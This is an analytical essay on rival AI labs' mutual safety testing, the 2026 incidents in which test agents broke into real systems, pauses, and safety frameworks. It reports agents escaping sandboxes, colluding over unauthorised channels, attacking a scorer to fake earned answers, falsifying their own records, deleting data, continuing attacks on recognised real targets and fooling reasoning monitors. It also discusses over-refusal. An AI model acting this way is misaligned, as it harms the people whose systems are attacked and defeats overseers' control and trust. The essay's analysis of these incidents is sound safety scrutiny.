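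OpenAI's red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had found the prompts for its long instruction tests in much this way, and OpenAI said it therefore expected Claude to do well on them. It had also developed the scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. When either company reported that its rival did better on such a test, the result was therefore weaker evidence in the rival's favor than it seemed. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company that runs the same test on every new model has had time to fix the failures.

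An unfamiliar interface caused more trouble for OpenAI's models. In most of its tests, Anthropic made them call tools by writing text in a format it had built for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, often by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic acknowledged that this put OpenAI's models in "a more difficult and more unfamiliar setting" than their intended one.

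The auditor's comparison of o3 with Claude was also uneven because Anthropic switched off Claude's extended reasoning, while o3 reasons before every reply. It's hard to say whether Claude would have done better with reasoning on. OpenAI usually left it on in its own tests, but in one where users pressed a maths tutor to give away the answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning easily beat Opus 4 with it.

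The companies also judged refusals differently. OpenAI thought Claude declined too many factual questions, and Anthropic thought o3 declined too many harmless tasks. On one of OpenAI's factual tests, Claude and o3 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer, but one answers 30 out of 100 questions and the other answers all 100. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, the first model scores 7.5 and the second scores 25. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, they score −15 and −50. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the right balance probably lay between the two companies' models, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

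### Models that grade their own family

A Claude model scored Anthropic's transcripts, and a language model may favour writing that resembles its own. Anthropic's lead author, Bowman, knew of this risk, having posted in April 2024 about research titled *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Anthropic withheld the name of each tested model from the judge, except where a model identified itself, but the judge could still favour Claude's writing if it recognised the style as its own.

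Claude, as the grader, scored o3 above the Claude models, which favouritism can't explain. Favouritism could have widened the Claude models' lead over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. However, Anthropic also published excerpts from the conversations, so readers can recognise a failure, such as explaining how to prepare a biological weapon, without relying on Claude's scores.

OpenAI's automatic grader wrongly failed some answers from every model, but it happened to do so more often with Claude. In one test, a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against certain tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which ignored the request and listed lawful ways to screen tenants. After reading many of the supposed failures, OpenAI concluded that these errors accounted for most of the gap between Claude and its own reasoning models. This conclusion reduced OpenAI's lead, so readers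 have good reason to believe it.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) objects to model judges more generally because they replace an explainable measure with an opaque one and don't establish a verifiable right answer. A company can partly guard against family bias by using judges from several developers, as *SpecEval* (2025) did when it checked 16 models from six companies against their makers' published rules.

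In a later test of political even-handedness, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had also graded, according to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. The two disagreed most about Llama 4, a Meta model. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful but avoided the request. Neither grader belongs to Llama's family, so judges can also disagree because they apply different standards.

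### What reciprocity did for trust

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models, whereas in the reactive devaluation experiments people judged a proposal from an opponent who was not judging one of theirs. If Anthropic had exaggerated the faults of GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have done the same to Claude. If OpenAI had dismissed Anthropic's tests as marketing, others could have said the same about OpenAI's. This should make both companies more careful, and it gives readers a reason to trust the results a little more than they would a one-sided attack.

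Testing each other also gives both companies a reason to be lenient. Because they exchanged results before publication, each could have softened its wording in return for similar treatment, without readers knowing. The published findings don't look lenient, though nobody outside the companies knows what they left out. Anthropic described OpenAI's models helping would-be terrorists, and OpenAI printed reasoning in which Opus 4 planned how to avoid admitting that it had broken a rule.

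Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings on the same day, so neither could shape the coverage first. News coverage such as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported the praise for o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1's cooperation with misuse, and Claude's refusals together, so readers saw criticism of both companies whichever one they favored.

Outsiders could check some of the findings because the companies had tested released models. Anyone with an account could ask GPT-4.1 or Opus 4 similar questions, and Anthropic was releasing several of its test materials, including SHADE-Arena and an auditing agent. But outsiders couldn't get either company to relax its filters, so they could repeat only part of the work.

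It was also easier for both companies to admit faults because newer models were already on sale and the tests came too late to delay the release of any model they covered. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1, a successor to Opus 4, so both could present the worst findings as facts about older models.

As with the other public cases, we can't tell from this exchange whether the source of the findings affected how the companies received them, because neither company received the same findings from a neutral laboratory or from a rival that had not let its own models be tested in return.

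### What each company did with the results

OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's praise of o3 as "external validation" of results it had already obtained internally. It responded to the criticism by saying that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its existing research priorities. Both statements may be true, but they imply that OpenAI learned little from Anthropic's findings.

OpenAI mentioned GPT-5 repeatedly and said that the new model had improved on misuse, sycophancy and hallucination. It attributed the improvement on misuse partly to Safe Completions, its own training technique, and said it was already working hard on sycophancy. It did not credit Anthropic's tests with any change to GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about a month after Anthropic finished testing, so the tests are unlikely to have influenced it much.

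OpenAI had recommended "specific attention" to Claude's refusals of factual questions. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for showing it limitations in its models, but did not promise to reduce these refusals. It reported that Opus 4.1 showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy, and that recent changes to its standing instructions should also reduce sycophancy. Anthropic had measured both problems with its own auditor, so it could have made these improvements without OpenAI's help.

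Each company acknowledged the other's findings, and OpenAI compared at least some of them with its own results. Neither company named a change it had made to a model because of the other's findings. Both were more specific about what they had learned as testers. Anthropic said the work had helped it improve its tools, and OpenAI concluded that more standardized test software would make future exchanges easier.

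### The quarrel over access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude between the tests and their publication. Wired first reported this on 1 August, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes part of its report, which dates the decision to Tuesday, 29 July. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product.

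The American Bazaar, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models at coding, writing and safety. An OpenAI spokesperson called this "industry standard". Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reports that Hannah Wong of OpenAI also complained that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. She was appealing to reciprocity, on which the safety tests also depended.

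Both companies published their findings as planned despite the dispute, because Anthropic had finished its tests weeks earlier. Anthropic said that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception may be hard to police, because a question about computer security can serve a safety test or help a competitor improve its product, and the company that answers it can't see how the other will use the answer.

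### Attempts at a sequel

Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the tests, hoped they would become a "regular practice", iAfrica reported. Both companies also hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do something similar. But Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. The work took a lot of organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models, and they thought publishing test materials for everyone would be easier to scale.

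In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a second exchange. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep any of the other's data.

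News outlets disagreed about whether the talks were continuing. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* said they were, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that nobody had presented the agreement as complete. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary, but The Information's headline also implies that the companies had stopped short of a deal.

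Ehsan suggests some obstacles to any such agreement. A tester learns where its rival's model breaks, which is a commercial secret. The tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. The promise to keep no data seems designed to address that concern.

A rival's written warning of a danger also creates a liability risk. If the company releases the model anyway, people harmed by it can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". He may have meant that companies would therefore act on warnings, but the liability also gives their lawyers a reason not to ask for any. Testing each other's models doesn't remove this risk, because both companies would be taking it on.

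Neither company appears to have published a second mutual test by mid-November 2026, and no other pair of leading developers appears to have published a mutual test. Anthropic continued on its own, running simulations of harmful behaviour on its own models and on those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026). This covered more of the industry than the 2025 exchange, but the other companies did not test Claude in return as part of the project, so a sceptical reader has more reason to ask whether Anthropic chose scenarios that suited its own models.

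Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that companies still did much of their own safety testing that November. When they gave outsiders more access, they chose organisations that don't sell rival models. Anthropic chose METR, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three others, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI agreed to show these evaluators source code and training data, far more than the API access that it and Anthropic had discussed giving each other.

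## The agent break-ins of 2026: one developer's report sets off reviews at others

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents and found three break-ins it had not known about. Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, so the causal link is clearer here than for OpenAI's restrictions on hacking, where it had to be inferred from the order of events. The two companies disagreed for several weeks about what such incidents meant.

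### From OpenAI's disclosure to Anthropic's search

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

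The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against misuse to find out how much the models could do, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Using a talk OpenAI gave in August, the software developer Simon Willison pieced together how the company discovered its part in the attack (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). By his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack first, had already done so.

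Anthropic started its review on 23 July "in response to this incident" (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, identified three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

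Anthropic had checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and the three incidents involved six of them. That is about one run in 23,500, but it doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because Anthropic did not say how many of the runs had a working connection.

Willison (2026), writing about Anthropic's findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, thought every AI lab needed to pay attention. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. This was good advice, and it also suited Anthropic, which would look less careless if its competitors found incidents of their own.

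### How far Anthropic took up the finding

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report and checked whether the same thing had happened with its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, says OpenAI's disclosure made clear that Anthropic should strengthen the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which a model runs. Anthropic could not have learned this from its own incidents, because someone had left the internet connection open and the models did not need to break out.

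Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules, such as confirming before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. This came close to making the lesson a standing requirement, but the rules govern how people test a model, not whether Anthropic may release it, so they are not a new condition in its safety framework. Still, Anthropic went much further than it did after the mutual tests of 2025, when neither company named a change it had made to a model because of the other's findings.

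Some of the new rules may have come from OpenAI's experience or from Anthropic's own. OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks its agents discussed with one another during the incident. Five days after OpenAI published these figures, Anthropic told its testers to confirm that every task can be solved. Anthropic also had its own reason for the rule, because in two of its incidents Claude had turned to outside systems after failing to reach its intended target.

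Anthropic was also worried about faulty tasks before July. In April, for about a month, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models learn by trial and error. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of those it was using, and OpenAI's disclosure can't have caused that work.

The finding was unusually easy for a rival to accept. OpenAI was admitting a serious failure, and the victim had already confirmed the break-in. More importantly, Anthropic didn't have to believe OpenAI's account of the details, because it could look for the same problem in its own records. The outsiders who doubted Anthropic's espionage report in 2025 had no such records.

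An earlier warning from METR, a neutral organisation, had apparently not been enough to start this search. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of their sandboxes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR models and private information for that report. Anthropic acted on OpenAI's report within two days, despite their rivalry. This does not show that developers trust a rival more than METR, since OpenAI was reporting a much graver event with a named victim.

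### Meta, Google and the shared supplier

Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, and Google confirmed one around 19 September. These dates are consistent with each company's report prompting the next company to look, but they don't prove it. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that supplies evaluations to AI developers. Irregular could have privately warned its other clients, who would then have needed no prompting from a rival. Journalists' questions could also have prompted a search or a disclosure.

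Irregular's public comments don't settle this. The company called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that an Irregular spokesperson praised Anthropic's transparency and said the company was still conducting its own investigation. The praise is weak evidence that Anthropic handled the matter well, because Anthropic is Irregular's customer.

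On 4 August, Britain's AISI reported an incident of its own, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain the model's actions.

A developer that has published nothing may have searched its records and found no break-ins, concealed an incident, or never searched. A company gains little by announcing a clean search, since outsiders can't check the result, and one that finds a break-in the victim hasn't noticed may be tempted to keep quiet. A list of published incidents will therefore make the most open companies look the most dangerous.

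### "Closer to a harness and operational failure"

After commending OpenAI in July, Anthropic listed how its own case differed. It judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task.) On this view, people had set up the tests badly, and Claude had behaved more or less reasonably given what they had told it. The comparison implied that OpenAI's models had a worse problem.

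Anthropic's first point was that it had found the incidents through a "proactive review", before the victims had noticed anything. The review was proactive in relation to the victims, but Anthropic began it in response to a competitor's failure. Anthropic also took about three months to discover its earliest known incident, whereas OpenAI identified its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack about a week after the attack ended.

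Its second point was that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. The facts support this distinction, but they don't show that Claude would have stayed inside a sealed environment, because none of these incidents tested that. Leaving a connection open is also a more basic mistake for a company than missing an unknown flaw.

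Anthropic's argument that Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise was weaker. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But by the company's own account, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Readers of the July post could already see that bad test design didn't explain everything.

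Anthropic pointed out that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real. It warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but still cited the model's behaviour as grounds for "cautious optimism".

Journalists mostly reported the distinction. Axios corrected its story to say that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* described the models as operating as intended in each case, although Anthropic itself had written that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour.

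By 31 August Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. In an assessment published on 9 September, it withdrew the July interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task.

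Anthropic had reached this view partly by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, often after changing the evidence it sees. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic restarted the newest model, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, may have been luck.

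The damage also looked worse by September. In July, Anthropic had said Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The July label favored Anthropic, and the later evidence did not support it. Anthropic may have been hasty rather than calculating, since it published within a week of finding the incidents and included facts that counted against its own conclusion. Readers have good reason to believe the September correction because it made both the models and the earlier post look worse.

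Even in the correction, Anthropic stressed that Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, had not coordinated with other agents or tried to hide evidence. The difference in coordination proves little, because each Claude instance was working in isolation, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that shared a piece of internal software.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts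 with the models' written reasoning.

METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents broke in to get the test's answers. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make the answers look honestly earned.

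OpenAI published its own findings the same day, 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but added that concern about the scorer had kept many agents going after they had the right answer. The investigators and the company had worked from overlapping records but stressed different causes. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published and had not agreed to confirm its claims.

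OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to focus their investigation on a short period before and during the attack. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own response and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 pieces of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They said the cuts had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

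They had other reasons for caution. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR and Redwood also acknowledged considering whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected their judgement when they drafted and edited the report, though they stood by its conclusions. The disclosure helps readers, but they still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical.

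The narrow scope matters most for the question of why OpenAI did not stop its agents earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. On 27 June another alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. These admissions are fairly credible because they damage OpenAI. But OpenAI chose which warnings to describe, and METR and Redwood did not examine how it had handled them. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser rather than an independent investigator.

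OpenAI also claimed that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test favoured the system because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own new monitors and found that those reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Its separate live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI could use this finding, since it now requires reasoning monitors for many of its most capable models, but there is no public sign that it has tested for the same weakness.

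Hugging Face published its own account in late July, which provided another check. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's, with code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, and noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". As the victim, Hugging Face had little reason to excuse the intruder, but by then it was working closely with OpenAI and had joined its programme for defenders.

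Anthropic signed an agreement covering its own incidents that gives METR more time and broader access than OpenAI did. The first term is eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR before the outside investigation began, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Because Anthropic used its own model to review its own models' behavior, METR's access will also be useful for checking that result.

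METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents. The work on Anthropic it published on 5 November concerned how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that the investigation of the break-ins is separate. Until METR publishes its findings, nearly everything the public knows about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic.

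### Whether to pause

The developers also disagreed in public about whether to slow down. On 14 August Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Four days later OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

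OpenAI and Anthropic could have reached different decisions by applying the same standard to different facts, without either dismissing the other's evidence. OpenAI had suffered the larger incident and could not yet rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra. Anthropic had found smaller incidents and, at that point, had traced them mainly to a faulty test.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a pause could delay new products. But OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety and ethics staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and said more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign and a possible guide for other developers.

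The two companies acted more alike than their public statements suggested. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that, after the incidents, it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It had also paused outside hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented this as the same step its rival had taken. Anthropic gave no exact dates for the training pause, but the pause may well have been under way when the company argued that its safeguards made one unnecessary.

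Both companies' pauses were partial. Anthropic paused training only in the environments it considered higher-risk, and most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI's pause was broader. Even after it ended, many projects had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

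OpenAI and Anthropic had also come to similar views about causes and remedies. Fortune (2026) pointed out that both blamed their reinforcement learning environments, in which a model can earn a reward by cheating. Both introduced tools to catch dangerous behaviour as it happens. OpenAI's staff must pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, while Anthropic's tool blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. The companies may have borrowed from each other, but the similarity could also be because each had just learned that its monitoring was too slow. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic's incidents in its post of 26 August, so the public evidence mainly shows Anthropic learning from OpenAI.

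Anthropic used OpenAI's incident to test whether rewarding cheating in training can lead a model to carry out such attacks. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then placed it in simulations that drew partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tried to break out and attack other systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested misbehaved as badly, and Anthropic suggested that its efforts to remove such environments were a major reason. The experiment supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had the problem under control. Nine days later, the company reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs of another simulation, and that two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent.

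METR's work in November also bears on Anthropic's case against a pause. Its researchers compared private information with the public risk report Anthropic had issued in August, apparently the same 186-page document. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, they concluded that the report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Safeguards may be too slow if progress is faster than they were designed for. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

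## How written safety frameworks spread among competitors

When OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much work to pause in August 2026, each had a safety framework to consult. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and about two years later a dozen other developers had their own. Developers adopted frameworks far more widely than they took up Anthropic's warnings about hacking or the mutual tests of 2025. But the frameworks differ greatly in what they commit a company to, and several let a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

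### From one framework to thirteen

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed written safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic put the idea into practice that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic wants risk governance to be "exportable", so it presumably hoped that other developers would copy its policy.

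Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them afterwards. Google DeepMind revised its framework that February, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones.

METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories that had not published one, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, had counted thirteen that October because it included Shanghai AI Laboratory (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). There appears to be no newer full count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers only nine leading companies. It found that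 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks and that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral did not.

Lawmakers then built on the practice. A developer can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that commits it to having a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. These companies now have a framework as a standing requirement set by legislators, rather than as a practice learned from a rival.

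### What developers copied and what they changed

In most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. METR found these capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic calls them "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon "Critical Capability Thresholds", while OpenAI labels capabilities "High" or "Critical". All twelve developers describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe how they protect model weights from theft. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

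Some thresholds are close paraphrases of one another. One of Anthropic's concerns a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "novice" actors with a basic relevant background, and one of Microsoft's thresholds refers to people with a medium level of skill, such as a scientific education.

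The frameworks differ more in their baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with having no generative AI. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. On a strict reading, a model with an equally capable competitor could never meet this test. Meta's 2026 version also counts a model as critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe.

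Developers also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets the thresholds at more than fifty deaths or grave injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework with thresholds close to the legal ones, and reserves its Responsible Scaling Policy for more extreme risks.

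The Canadian company Cohere rejected part of the standard list of risks. It left out the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously because it considered the studies of that risk methodologically immature. It objected to the evidence rather than to the companies that had published it.

### Scores for substance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0 per cent on a criterion it left out and 100 per cent on one the developer met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The table gives the overall scores and those for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

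| Developer | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18 per cent. A developer with that score could have tripled it to 54 per cent by copying the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks already published.

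The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and the best provisions combined would score 75 per cent. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI developers didn't need to invent these practices. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had the only full risk committee at management level, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. Leading developers may have overlooked smaller companies' ideas, but smaller companies may also promise more because fewer people hold them to their promises.

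The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and it scores companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. This means a careful company scores badly if its framework is terse, and a company can earn credit for promises it breaks. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

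In 2026, an expert panel graded safety frameworks for the Future of Life Institute and gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no frameworks and received a D−, so xAI gained very little by publishing one. The panel complained that xAI had not specified who makes decisions, which left its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

An earlier set of promises had a similar weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked sixteen companies' public documents against the commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Those eleven may still have protected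 their weights, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, but outsiders had only their promises to go on.

### Why the practice spread

Government pressure best explains the growth from three frameworks to twelve. All twelve developers in METR's count had signed the Seoul commitments, and several published around the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have no frameworks. But six signatories failed to publish, so signing was not always enough. The Seoul commitments cannot explain the first three frameworks, although the White House had obtained safety commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy.

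METR's influence is clearest in the design of the frameworks. It proposed the idea before any developer had adopted it, and it still offers example drafts and advice. A neutral promoter also lets a company adopt a practice without conceding that a competitor thought of it first. Menon and her coauthors found this kind of loss of status inside firms. The companies' different names for their frameworks fit this explanation, but companies usually name their own policies anyway.

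Anthropic may have persuaded its rivals by example. Once it had published a framework, the others could no longer easily claim that a framework was impractical. OpenAI's framework appeared only three months later, but no public record shows whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, METR or its own staff.

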